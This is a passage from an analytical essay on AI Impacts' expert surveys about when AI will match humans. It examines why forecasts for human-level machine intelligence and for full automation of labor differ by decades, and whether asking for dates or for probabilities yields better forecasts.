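The forecasts don't show that pessimism. In 2016 the median forecast was 30 years for surgeons, whose work depends on manual skill, and 50 years for AI researchers, who work mostly with their minds. In 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of installing the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, slightly sooner than researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years) or proving publishable theorems (22 years). Of the five job categories that respondents most often named as the last to be automated, only healthcare, with 56 of the 312 answers,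 clearly involves much physical work.

Physical work also can't explain why the forecast for automating the AI researcher's job was ten years later than the forecast for HLMI. Even a machine that could perform only mental tasks should be able to do almost all of that job.

A more promising version is that respondents may have read "every task" as every well-specified problem. They were machine learning researchers, and in machine learning a task usually means a specified problem with a way of scoring the answer, such as labelling images or translating sentences. An occupation also involves deciding which problems to work on, dealing with unexpected situations and taking responsibility for the result. Under that reading, HLMI could arrive long before machines could replace a manager.

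On this reading, a job should have a later forecast date than a similar, demanding task. The best comparison in the 2016 data is between the job of AI researcher and the task of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving publishable theorems (task) | 10 | 50 | 90 | 20% | 40% |
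| AI researcher (occupation) | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% | 10% |

The job comes later than the task in every column except one, where the medians are equal, and the difference is large in the fixed-years form. The comparison is imperfect because mathematics and AI are different fields. The task questions also gave labs almost a year to build the system, which makes the tasks easier regardless of how people understand the word "task".

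Answers to the survey's questions about an intelligence explosion limit how much this reading can explain. One question asked respondents to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" afterwards. AI Impacts gives the 2016 medians as 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. In 2023 the thirty-year figure was 60%. Once machines are vastly better than people at every profession, every occupation is automatable, so FAOL can't come later than that point.

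The two forecasts can be combined. Suppose that HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 45 years, that the further step has an even chance of following within 30 years after that, and that the chance per year is constant in both stages. The probability that the further step has not happened after *t* years is then

S(t) = (45 × 2^(−t/45) − 30 × 2^(−t/30)) / (45 − 30).

At 90 years this is (11.25 − 3.75)/15, or one half. Machines vastly better than people at all professions therefore have a 50% chance of existing after 90 years, 32 years before the published date for FAOL, although FAOL is an easier condition to meet. With the raw median of 40 years for HLMI, the same calculation gives about 85 years, slightly earlier than the 90 years that respondents entered for FAOL.

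The respondents' answers therefore allow a delay of at most about 45 years between HLMI and full automation. Even a delay that long requires them to believe that machines will take as long to do every job slightly better than people as to do every job vastly better. The narrow reading of "task" may explain some of the 77-year gap, but not all of it. The answers also suggest that thinking about all professions doesn't in itself lead people to give a date more than a century away, since when they start from HLMI, respondents expect machines to surpass people in every profession within a few decades.

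### Thinking about jobs first

The remaining difference is how respondents reached their answers. The HLMI group read a definition and gave a forecast, while the occupations group considered five individual jobs and had to think of one that would take the longest to automate.

Searching for the hardest job to automate probably had a large effect on the forecasts. The median forecasts for the last job and for FAOL are nearly identical at all three probability levels, as expected if the last job determines when every job is automatable. In effect, the occupations group estimated when the hardest job they could think of would become automatable, while the survey did not ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task.

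Slight evidence suggests that the HLMI group did not do so unprompted. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median forecast for proving publishable theorems was 50 years away, ten years later than for HLMI, although HLMI includes that task. This evidence is thin because at most 26 people gave dates for the theorems, and both the aggregate forecasts and the fixed-years answers put the two events in the right order.

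#### Breaking an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, so they give it a higher probability. In one of their studies, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which together make up the same category, added up to 73%.

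Applied to FAOL, this points to a later date. Natural causes cover a death from heart disease *or* cancer *or* something else, so listing the parts reminds people of more ways for the event to happen. Full automation needs surgeons *and* AI researchers *and* everyone else to be replaceable, so listing jobs reminds people of more ways for it to fail:

P(no FAOL by *t*) = P(surgeons not automatable by *t*, or AI researchers not, or managers not, …).

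A longer list of possible failures makes failure seem more likely, and FAOL correspondingly less likely by any given date.

AI researchers make this sort of error too. The 2023 survey randomly gave respondents different versions of a question about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 1,321 people estimated the chance of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their average 16.2%. Another 661 estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10% and their average 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The averages are 3.2 points apart, about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 averages differed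 in the same direction (15.7% and 20.5%), but with about 150 people in each group, that difference was less than two standard errors.

As with the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, two groups from the same population judged two events, one of which logically includes the other, and put them in the wrong order. But the effect on extinction estimates is much smaller, and it comes from naming one cause rather than from working through a series of questions.

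#### Starting from a number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel's number was obviously irrelevant.

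Anchoring could produce early FAOL dates if respondents stayed close to their first forecast (10 years for the truck driver), or late dates if they stayed close to their most recent one (100 years for the last job). The medians fit the second pattern. But a person who puts the last job 100 years away should also put FAOL at least that far away. Copying the previous answer and reasoning correctly from it lead to nearly the same date, so the data don't show which one respondents did.

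The same article includes an experiment that could explain an early HLMI date. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, which succeed only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little for the repetition. Someone forecasting HLMI could make the same mistake by thinking of a typical hard task, judging that machines will probably do it within 40 years, and adjusting too little for the word "every".

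Small example probabilities can also change people's answers a lot. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, published in 2023, on the risk of human extinction. Some participants first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell which mattered, and AI Impacts warns that nobody seems to have repeated it.

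In the fixed-years form of the occupations block, respondents' earlier answers may have lowered their estimates for FAOL. Before reaching that question, they had given median probabilities of 0% within 20 years for the job they expected to be among the last automated and 1% for the AI researcher. After those answers, a figure like 0.01% for FAOL would seem natural. People in the HLMI group had not just given such low answers, and their median for the same period was 10%.

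Thinking about jobs first fits the most evidence. It explains why FAOL closely matches the last job, why the gap appears in both answer forms, and why the delay is shorter when people start from HLMI. It doesn't fully explain the late date for the AI researcher job, which respondents gave before they had to name a last job. But they saw that job on the same screen as the other three, so they may already have been comparing jobs and looking for obstacles.

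### Easy tasks as examples

The HLMI date might be the anomaly. The survey also asked about narrow tasks such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, most of which respondents expected AI to do within about ten years. If they took these tasks as typical of "every task", they would naturally have given an early date for HLMI.

In the 2016 survey, the HLMI question was in part 1 of the 7-part questionnaire and the narrow tasks were in part 5, so respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive before they saw the tasks. Seeing the tasks first therefore can't explain the gap in that survey.

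In the 2022 questionnaire, as in 2016, the occupations block came before part 2. For 2023, AI Impacts mentions "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" but doesn't list them on its results page, so the tasks may have come before HLMI that year. If they did, and if they pulled the HLMI date earlier, the wait for HLMI should have shrunk much more between 2022 and 2023 than the wait for FAOL. The wait for HLMI shrank by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%, so the new order had little effect on the gap, although it makes the 13-year change in the HLMI date slightly harder to interpret.

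### Reluctance to forecast machines in charge

Full automation of labor (FAOL) includes the work of managers, generals and heads of government, so if machines could do every job better than people, they could run companies and countries. Many researchers think of AI as a tool under human control, and some commentators suggest that these researchers predict a distant date for FAOL to avoid that conclusion.

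Some researchers dislike the idea that AI will control people or make them obsolete. The 2016 survey asked what people most often misunderstand about AI, and 74 respondents described one such misunderstanding. AI Impacts sorted their answers into categories. Eleven respondents mentioned the belief that AI will control us or be in conflict with us, and 7 mentioned the expectation that humans will become obsolete. An answer could fall into more than one category, so at most 18 of the 74, about a quarter, mentioned either.

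Even if that quarter rejected full automation entirely, the median would not rise enough to explain the gap. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents had answered "never" for FAOL and the rest had given the dates that the HLMI group gave for HLMI, the overall median would have been about the 66th percentile of the HLMI answers. That is at most 50 years, since the 85th percentile was 50, but the actual FAOL median was 70.

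A reluctance to imagine machines governing should have made forecasts for HLMI later too, since "every task" includes governing as much as "all occupations" does. It might still affect FAOL more if thinking about occupations brought powerful people to mind, but none of the four jobs in the survey involves much authority over others. When respondents themselves named the last job to be automated in the 2023 survey, management came only fourth. The median respondent in 2016 also gave a 50% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, which does not suggest that respondents were avoiding the subject.

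### What respondents said about the questions

In 2016, a random tenth of each group saw an optional box for comments on their "interpretation" of the question, and another tenth saw a box asking which considerations had been important. The 2022 questionnaire also had both boxes after the FAOL question. These comments are the most direct evidence of how respondents read "task" and "occupation".

AI Impacts' page of 2016 results summarises the answers about misunderstandings but includes nothing from these comment boxes. There can't be many comments from that year, since only about ten people (a tenth of 97) saw the box, and it was optional. The 2023 survey had 774 people in the FAOL group and 1,714 in the HLMI group, so it could have produced several times as many comments if the organisers showed the boxes to a similar share. AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 dataset, so any comments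 in it would be easy to sort by how each person understood the question.

The other direct evidence comes from testing, in which AI Impacts asked test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. The suggestions about physical work and adoption came from these tests, but Grace and colleagues do not report how many people read the questions in either way. Some of the testers were students, who may have read the questions differently from published researchers.

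### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each change in the table would go to a random part of the sample and would test one explanation.

| Change | Explanation tested | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add the assumption about science to the FAOL question | Expected disruption | FAOL moves much earlier |
| Call FAOL "the point when machines could do every job" | Adoption | FAOL moves much earlier |
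| Add "including physical work and whole occupations" to the HLMI question | Narrow reading of "task" | HLMI moves later |
| Ask about FAOL with no questions about jobs first | Thinking about jobs | FAOL moves close to HLMI |
| Ask the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first | Searching for the hardest case | HLMI moves close to FAOL |
| Put only easy or only hard narrow tasks before the HLMI question | Example tasks | HLMI dates differ between the two groups |

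One survey could test several of these changes by independently randomising whether the question contains the assumption about science, whether questions about jobs come first, and whether the question is about tasks or occupations. That makes eight versions. In 2023, 2,488 people answered either the HLMI or the FAOL question, which would give about 311 people per version. The FAOL date from 774 people had a margin of roughly seven years either way, so the margin for 311 people would be about eleven. A feature responsible for half of a 69-year gap would be clearly visible, and comparing the four versions that have it with the four that don't would make it clearer still.

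Asking one person both questions would test whether respondents think HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If people who see both give FAOL an equal or earlier date, the gap probably comes from answering each question without the other in mind. If they still put FAOL decades later, they must think the definitions differ, and they could explain how in a follow-up question. The order should be random, because people tend to make their second answer agree with their first. Asking both would add little work for respondents, since nearly all of them already answer a question about the long-run impact of HLMI (2,704 of 2,778 did in 2023). Most people in the occupations group therefore already think about HLMI at some point, but they don't give a date for it.

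The published data would allow a weaker test without a new survey. Respondents reported how much thought they had previously given to when HLMI will arrive. If the gap comes from improvised answers, it should be smaller among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal". If it comes from a real difference in meaning between the two questions, it should be about the same size in that group. These respondents may differ from the others in other ways, but they were still assigned to the two questions at random.

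The reports on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys describe no experiment of this kind on the HLMI and FAOL questions. The organisers did vary single phrases in two other questions in 2023. When they asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they added an example about reducing bias in AI models to the definition shown to half of the respondents. The answers did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.564, 1,329 respondents). They also added "within the next 100 years" to one version of the extinction question. The median was 5% with or without the phrase, and the average was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without it. A shorter period should lower the estimate, but this difference is too small to rule out chance. These two small wording changes had little effect, which is a reason to test the questions about jobs before the individual phrases.

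## Whether asking for dates or for probabilities gives better forecasts

The published HLMI forecast gives equal weight to the group asked for dates and the group asked for probabilities, though their answers disagreed, because Grace and colleagues had found "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions". If one framing is better, averaging the two loses accuracy. In the 2023 survey, the choice of framing would move the HLMI date by 17 years.

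Grace and colleagues cite a 2013 conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and a 2016 journal article by Wallsten, Shlomi and colleagues as evidence that the two forms produce different answers. Both are about how to turn a person's beliefs about a quantity into a probability distribution. Psychologists can test a form on quantities with known answers, but nobody can do that yet for HLMI.

### Experiments on questions with known answers

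Participants in these experiments usually estimate a population or a price instead of a date, but the same two question forms apply, with fixed values in place of fixed years.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two directly, using a probability wheel (a disc with a marked sector, so that the chance of landing on it is known). Participants either looked for the value that matched a fixed probability on the wheel or looked for the probability that matched a fixed value. Fixing the values worked slightly but consistently better. Participants contradicted themselves less often, and their estimates were more accurate and more precise. They also worked a little faster, and most preferred this method. On this evidence, asking for probabilities at fixed years is slightly better than asking for dates.

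The margin was much larger in Hansson, Juslin and Winman's 2003 study, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. They asked 40 students about the populations of countries drawn at random from a United Nations list of 188. Half the students stated the smallest range that they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained a country's population. The other half saw those same ranges and gave the probability that each one contained the true figure. Each student stated or judged 120 ranges.

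Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of ranges that contained the true value. Students who stated ranges were significantly more overconfident than students who judged them (p = 0.004), though the judges were still overconfident by about ten percentage points. When the judges later stated their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

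Hansson and colleagues report that Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) had found the same pattern with one-sided questions, such as how likely it is that Burma has more than a certain number of inhabitants. These are closer to the survey's question "how likely is it that HLMI exists in 20 years", which is also one-sided.

People often give ranges that are too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' ranges should have contained 90% of the true values but contained only 30% to 35% on average.

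These findings mainly cast doubt on the 10% and 90% dates from the fixed-probabilities form. A range can be too narrow and still have its middle in the right place. The survey's best-known results are 50% dates, so even a severe bias of this kind might not affect them much.

The most recent large comparison, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), supports the other side. Its 1,147 participants answered forecasting questions in both forms over several surveys. One question was about the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In one form, participants gave the values they associated with 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other, they divided 100% among five ranges of values.

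| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation in accuracy that scores in the other surveys explained | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of the six-question sets (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |

The table shows that the fixed-probabilities form is better at identifying good forecasters, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. The table doesn't show that the form gives more accurate forecasts, because Zhu and colleagues scored the two forms by different rules and the accuracy figures can't be compared directly. Their simulations suggest that part of the difference between the forms comes from the scoring. When an outcome landed near its expected value, the scores in the fixed-values form bunched together, and when it landed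 far away, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some people given fixed probabilities answered with numbers that fell as the probabilities rose, or that rose and then fell. This agrees with Abbas and colleagues' finding that fixed values produce fewer contradictions. Machine learning researchers presumably make such mistakes less often than online volunteers, though some respondents to the AI surveys did give impossible answers.

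Accuracy matters more than the ability to rank individuals for someone who wants the group's forecast, as the organisers of the AI surveys did. The experiments therefore give some support to the fixed-years form. But its advantage is slight except at the extremes, and the three studies involved students, volunteers or quantities that vary within a familiar range.

#### Forecasts of when something will happen

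*Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a University of Maryland dissertation that Wallsten co-supervised, compares several ways of asking for the probability that an event will happen by given dates. It doesn't settle which of the survey's two forms is better, but three of its results are relevant to how the organisers used the fixed-years answers.

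Gamma curves fitted people's answers more closely than exponential curves, which have only one adjustable number, but the exponential curves gave more accurate forecasts. This is probably because the gamma curves were flexible enough to fit the noise in each person's answers. The AI surveys used gamma curves.

Asking a single forecaster about the same fixed dates every time worked best, but for a group it was better to ask different people about different random dates. Any fixed set of dates distorts answers in some direction, and the distortions don't cancel when everyone sees the same set. In the 2016 survey, everyone in the fixed-years form saw the same dates for a given question.

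The modelling method made the most difference when an event happened long after the last date forecasters had considered. The dissertation advises caution in treating such a forecast as the crowd's belief. The fixed-years answers about FAOL are an extreme case, with a median of 3% at the last date.

### Three mechanisms and the 2016 answers

Psychologists have documented several habits that could lead people to give different forecasts when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities. Each would produce a particular pattern, which can be compared with the 2016 responses.

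#### Treating the listed years as a hint

A respondent who sees "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" might assume that the organisers chose sensible dates and that the event will probably happen within that range. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people have a related bias towards spreading probability evenly over whatever possibilities they are given.

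The survey's three dates divide the future into four periods: the first ten years, the next ten, the thirty after that, and everything later. An even spread gives each period 25%, so a bias towards it would move the answers closer to 25%, 50% and 75%. Some answers about narrow tasks look a little like this. The median probabilities were 25%, 50% and 90% for writing a high-school history essay, and 25%, 50% and 80% for playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice.

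The drift would also explain why the fixed-years group gave lower chances to tasks that the other group thought nearly certain within ten years. But it doesn't explain the answers for FAOL. The fixed-probabilities group gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, so a drift towards 75% should have raised the fixed-years answer above 10%, but it was lower.

#### Compressing probabilities towards the middle

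People making risky choices typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, according to *Comparison of the Distortion of Probability Information in Decision Under Risk*. One explanation, in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), is that the brain stores probabilities imprecisely and its best guesses from those records are biased.

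If respondents distort their own probabilities in the same way when they type them, they might report a belief of 90% as 75% and a belief of 2% as 6%. Lowering high probabilities in this way would fit the answers for near-term tasks. But the same distortion raises small probabilities, so it can't explain why the median FAOL answers were as low as 0%, 0.01% and 3%.

Some researchers have reported the reverse distortion when people see probabilities as relative frequencies, with small probabilities pushed towards zero and large ones towards 100%. The first effect would fit the answers about FAOL, but the second would not fit those about near-term tasks. The survey asked for percentages in both cases, so there is no obvious reason for the distortion to switch direction between them.

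#### Stating ranges that are too narrow

The problem here is in the fixed-probabilities form, where the 10% and 90% dates work like the two ends of a range. Hansson and colleagues explain why such ranges are too narrow without assuming that people reason badly. In their model, someone who doesn't know Burma's population recalls a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative. Suppose four come to mind and one of them has between 25 and 60 million people. Asked for the chance that Burma falls in that range, the person says 25%, which is right on average even though each guess is rough. Asked for a range, the person bases it on the same four countries, which rarely include the largest and smallest populations, so the range is too narrow.

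The same reasoning can be applied to dates. Imagine a researcher who estimates how long a problem will take by recalling how long four similar problems took. For the 90% date, she gives the longest of the four. The chance that all four took less time than the true 90% point is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

so her 90% date is too early about two times in three. By the same argument, if she uses the shortest of the four for the 10% date, it is too late two times in three. When she is given a date and asked for a probability, she counts how many of the four problems were solved by then, and her answers are right on average.

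The effect can be strong. In one set of simulations, when people could remember only three countries, ranges meant to be 100% certain contained the true population only about half the time. Hansson and colleagues, who ran the simulations, also note that experts, who have more cases to recall, are often better calibrated. That might help AI researchers forecast narrow tasks, but they have no similar cases to recall for HLMI.

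Another possible explanation for narrow ranges is that people ignore the stated probability. In an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers gave equally wide ranges of working time whether they were asked to be 90%, 75% or 50% confident. People are less likely to have ignored the probabilities in the survey, where each person saw all three together and had to give three numbers.

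#### What the mechanisms leave unexplained

For each mechanism, the table shows whether the fixed-years group's chance would be higher or lower than the other group's at the dates when the other group's chance reached 90%, 50% and 10%.

| | At the 90% date | At the 50% date | At the 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed years as a hint | Lower | Lower at 10 years, higher at 40 or 50 | Higher |
| Compressed probabilities | Lower | Same | Higher |
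| Ranges too narrow | Lower | Same | Higher |
| 2016 answers, narrow tasks | Lower | Mixed, more often lower | Too few cases |
| 2016 answers, HLMI, FAOL and AI researcher | No shared date | Lower for HLMI and AI researcher | Lower for HLMI and FAOL |

All three mechanisms fit the first column, where the evidence from the narrow tasks is strongest. None of them explains the answers about distant events, for which the fixed-years group gave lower chances even at the early end. Because the mechanisms make similar predictions, the 2016 survey also can't show which of them affected the answers about the tasks.

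Something else must lower the answers about distant events, possibly the grammar of the questions. "How many years until you expect" implies that the event will happen, and someone with vague doubts still has to enter a number. "How likely is it that HLMI exists" doesn't imply this, so the same person can type 0% or 1%. Such doubts matter little for laundry folding and a great deal for full automation, so this would lower the fixed-years answers mainly for distant events, as observed. None of the experiments above tests this explanation. A simple test would be to add a "never" box to the fixed-probabilities form for a random half of the people who receive it and see how many tick it.

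If this is the cause, the fixed-probabilities form hides some respondents' real doubts, while the fixed-years form may let people express a passing doubt as near-certainty that an event won't happen.

### Scoring the two forms against outcomes

Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so the ten-year dates arrived in May and June 2026. Grace and colleagues noted that the near-term milestones would eventually provide evidence about how reliable the experts are. These milestones can also be used to compare asking for dates with asking for probabilities.

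The usual measure is the Brier score. For a forecast with probability *p*, it is

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all events, and lower is better. Certainty in the right outcome scores 0 and certainty in the wrong one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a higher score than that is worse than admitting ignorance.

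The fixed-probabilities medians imply a 90% chance within ten years both for answering factual questions using the internet and for folding laundry. The fixed-years medians were 50% and 55%, respectively. The table shows how each form would score if AI could do the task by then and if it could not.

| | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, if feasible by mid-2026 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
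| Factual questions, if not | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Laundry, if feasible by mid-2026 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Laundry, if not | 0.81 | 0.30 |

If only one of these tasks turned out feasible, the fixed-years form would have the better average, at 0.28 if laundry was the failure or 0.23 if the factual questions were, compared with 0.41 for the fixed-probabilities form in either case. If both were feasible, the fixed-probabilities form would have the better average, at 0.01 compared with 0.23. The scoring penalizes a confident forecast much more for being wrong than it rewards it for being right.

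For any task, the two forms give equally good forecasts, on average, when the true chance is halfway between their forecasts. The halfway point is 70% for factual questions and 72.5% for laundry. The fixed-probabilities form does better if the true chance is above that point.

The same arithmetic applies to all six tasks that the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance within ten years. The fixed-probabilities form has the better total score if at most one of the six fails, and the fixed-years form does if three or more fail. If two fail, the fixed-probabilities form scores better only if StarCraft is one of them, because the two groups' answers differed least on it.

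Deciding whether a task has become feasible is harder than scoring the forecasts. The survey's definition, reproduced by AI Impacts, covers what a lab could build "if they chose to", so a task that no lab has attempted can still count. For laundry, the system has to be as good and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, which a video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't establish. Judges would have to agree on what labs could have done by mid-2026, not just on what they had shown.

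### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore (2023) made an early comparison of the experts' forecasts for the narrow tasks with what AI systems had publicly achieved as of 1 March 2023, almost seven years after the survey. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

That is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore also tried moving all the forecasts. Dates 1.5 times as far away would have scored 0.26, and dates closer by the same factor would have scored 0.29. Both are worse than 0.25, so he found no sign that the experts were generally too early or too late.

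His verdicts involved judgement. After a reader's comments, he changed his view on two tasks, StarCraft and explaining a machine's moves in a game, and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. He counted only what had been publicly achieved, so he would have left out any capability that a lab kept to itself. In the forum version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he declined to revise the scores for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released later that month. Its capabilities seemed fully developed by February, but revising the scores went against his criteria.

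Levermore scored the answers of people who were asked for dates, so his score of 0.21 can't show which form gives better forecasts. The version of those answers with dates 1.5 times as far away scored worse. This is weak evidence for the fixed-probabilities form, because the fixed-years form put HLMI about 1.4 times as far away in the 2016 regression. But the fixed-years form did not delay every narrow task by the same factor.

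#### The exchange about a systematic effect

A reader suggested repeating the exercise with the fixed-years answers, and expected a worse score because they thought those forecasts were systematically later. The reply was that the survey alone didn't show a systematic effect. Of ten sampled forecasts that could be compared at ten years, five were later in the fixed-years form, three were the same and two were earlier.

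Transcribing speech, one of the ten tasks, is in the wrong group. People who gave dates put a 50% chance at ten years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 65% by then, so asking for probabilities produced the earlier forecast. With that corrected, asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for four tasks, the same for three and earlier for three, which makes the sceptic's case look stronger.

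But nine of the ten comparisons were at the 50% level, one was at 10%, and none was at 90%, where the gap between the two question forms is clearest. The sceptic was right that the effect is weak around the middle of the scale, though the sample could not have shown where it is strong.

In 2023 the first fixed date, ten years, had not yet arrived. The reader also proposed a way around this. If the chance per year is constant, a 50% chance in ten years means about a 37% chance in 6.7 years. Adding up these chances over all 32 tasks gives the number of tasks each form implied should have been feasible. For the fixed-probabilities form, the chances come from straight lines between the median dates.

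| | By March 2023 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities form | About 12 | 18 or 19 |
| Fixed-years form | 9 or 10 | About 13 |
| Levermore's count | 10 | |

The first figure is higher than Levermore's nine because nine counts only the tasks whose median 50% date had passed, while the sum also includes the smaller chances of the others. His count of ten is closer to the fixed-years form, but a couple of disputed verdicts would be enough to change that. This result favours the opposite form from his experiment with later dates, and neither result is strong.

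### Why the tasks cannot settle accuracy for HLMI

By mid-2026, the forecasts from the two question forms differ by five or six tasks. That may be enough to choose between them, depending on how closely the tasks are connected.

If the tasks were independent, like 32 separate coin tosses, the number achieved would typically differ from the forecast by two or three, so a difference of five or six would be fairly good evidence. But several of the tasks, including essays, factual questions, telephone banking and translation, depend on how well machines handle language, and one good language model could make them all feasible at once. Levermore faced this problem with GPT-4, a single release that put several of his verdicts in doubt.

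Correlation between tasks multiplies the variance of the total by about 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of tasks and *ρ* is the average correlation. With 32 tasks and a modest correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the factor is 10.3. The typical miss grows to about eight tasks, which is more than the difference between the forms. Even if every task had an undisputed verdict, the results would then be compatible with either form's forecasts.

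The comparison also depends on luck. The fixed-years form gives later forecasts, so it will score well if AI progress in the decade after 2016 was slower than researchers expected, and badly if it was faster. That would be true even if one form captured people's beliefs perfectly and the other distorted them. To separate the accuracy of a form from the speed of one decade's progress, researchers would need questions from several periods or fields, including some where progress was faster than expected and some where it was slower.

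Scoring the medians also has a weakness, because a median doesn't show how far individual forecasts were from it. It would be better to score each respondent's forecasts and compare the average scores for the two question forms, though with so few people per task those averages would be noisy too.

Results for narrow tasks may not carry over to HLMI, because asking for probabilities instead of dates seems mostly to have changed people's confidence about the tasks but to have moved the whole HLMI forecast later. The three familiar mechanisms fail for distant events, which suggests that different mechanisms are responsible for the two effects. If so, the same form could give better forecasts for laundry and worse ones for HLMI.

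HLMI provides only one outcome to score. The ten-year forecasts were almost useless for comparing the two forms, because both groups gave HLMI only a small chance by 2026. The forms differ clearly at 40 years, where the median probability is 50% on the fixed-probabilities form and 30% on the fixed-years form. If HLMI exists by 2056, their squared errors will be 0.25 and 0.49, respectively. If it doesn't, they will be 0.25 and 0.09.

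## What the year attributed to the experts can mean

The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. A writer who wants to say when "experts expect" machines to surpass people has to choose one of these dates, combine them, or quote neither. The choice depends on what the answers are evidence of.

### Combining the answers

Each respondent may have an opinion about when machines will outdo people, which each question measures with some error. The two questions are like two thermometers in the same room that show different temperatures. If nobody knows which is more accurate, averaging the two answers seems sensible.

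Some algebra supports this. Let *B* be the date respondents really believe in, and suppose the two questions produce *B* + *b₁* and *B* + *b₂*, where *b₁* and *b₂* are the errors caused by the wording. The average of the two dates is wrong by |*b₁* + *b₂*|/2, and

|*b₁* + *b₂*| / 2 ≤ (|*b₁*| + |*b₂*|) / 2.

The right-hand side is the expected error if you choose one of the two questions by tossing a coin. Averaging the two answers never gives a larger error than that, and it gives a smaller one whenever one answer is too high and the other too low.

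In his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations, resampling the smaller FAOL group so that both questions count equally, and takes the median of the respondents' curves. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The 80% year is earlier than the year the organisers' method gives for either question alone, because he also used the median instead of the average, which limits the effect of the most sceptical experts.

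He favours merging partly for practical reasons. He expects one number to spread whatever the organisers do, and thinks publishing two makes it easier for readers to pick the one that suits their preconceptions. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

He also advises against quoting 2073, or any other single year, where possible. A single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, or how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 between 25% and 100%. He is much more confident about showing this range than about merging the questions.

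For a short summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. His shortest version is that it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That is better than one date, but it leaves out the forecast's 40% chance of a date outside that range. He admits that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

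The weakness of merging is that someone has to decide how much each question counts. By Adamczewski's recalculation of the organisers' curves, the probability for 2110 is 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. If *w* is the weight on the HLMI question, the merged probability for 2110 is

50% + 30% × *w*.

Equal weights give 65%. Weighting by the number of respondents (1,714 and 774) gives 71%. Someone who thinks the FAOL group misunderstood the question would give the HLMI group all the weight (*w* = 1) and get 80%. The survey answers don't show which weight is right, because nobody has explained why the two groups disagree. If some of the FAOL group were forecasting a different event, or noticed obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked, averaging the two dates doesn't make sense.

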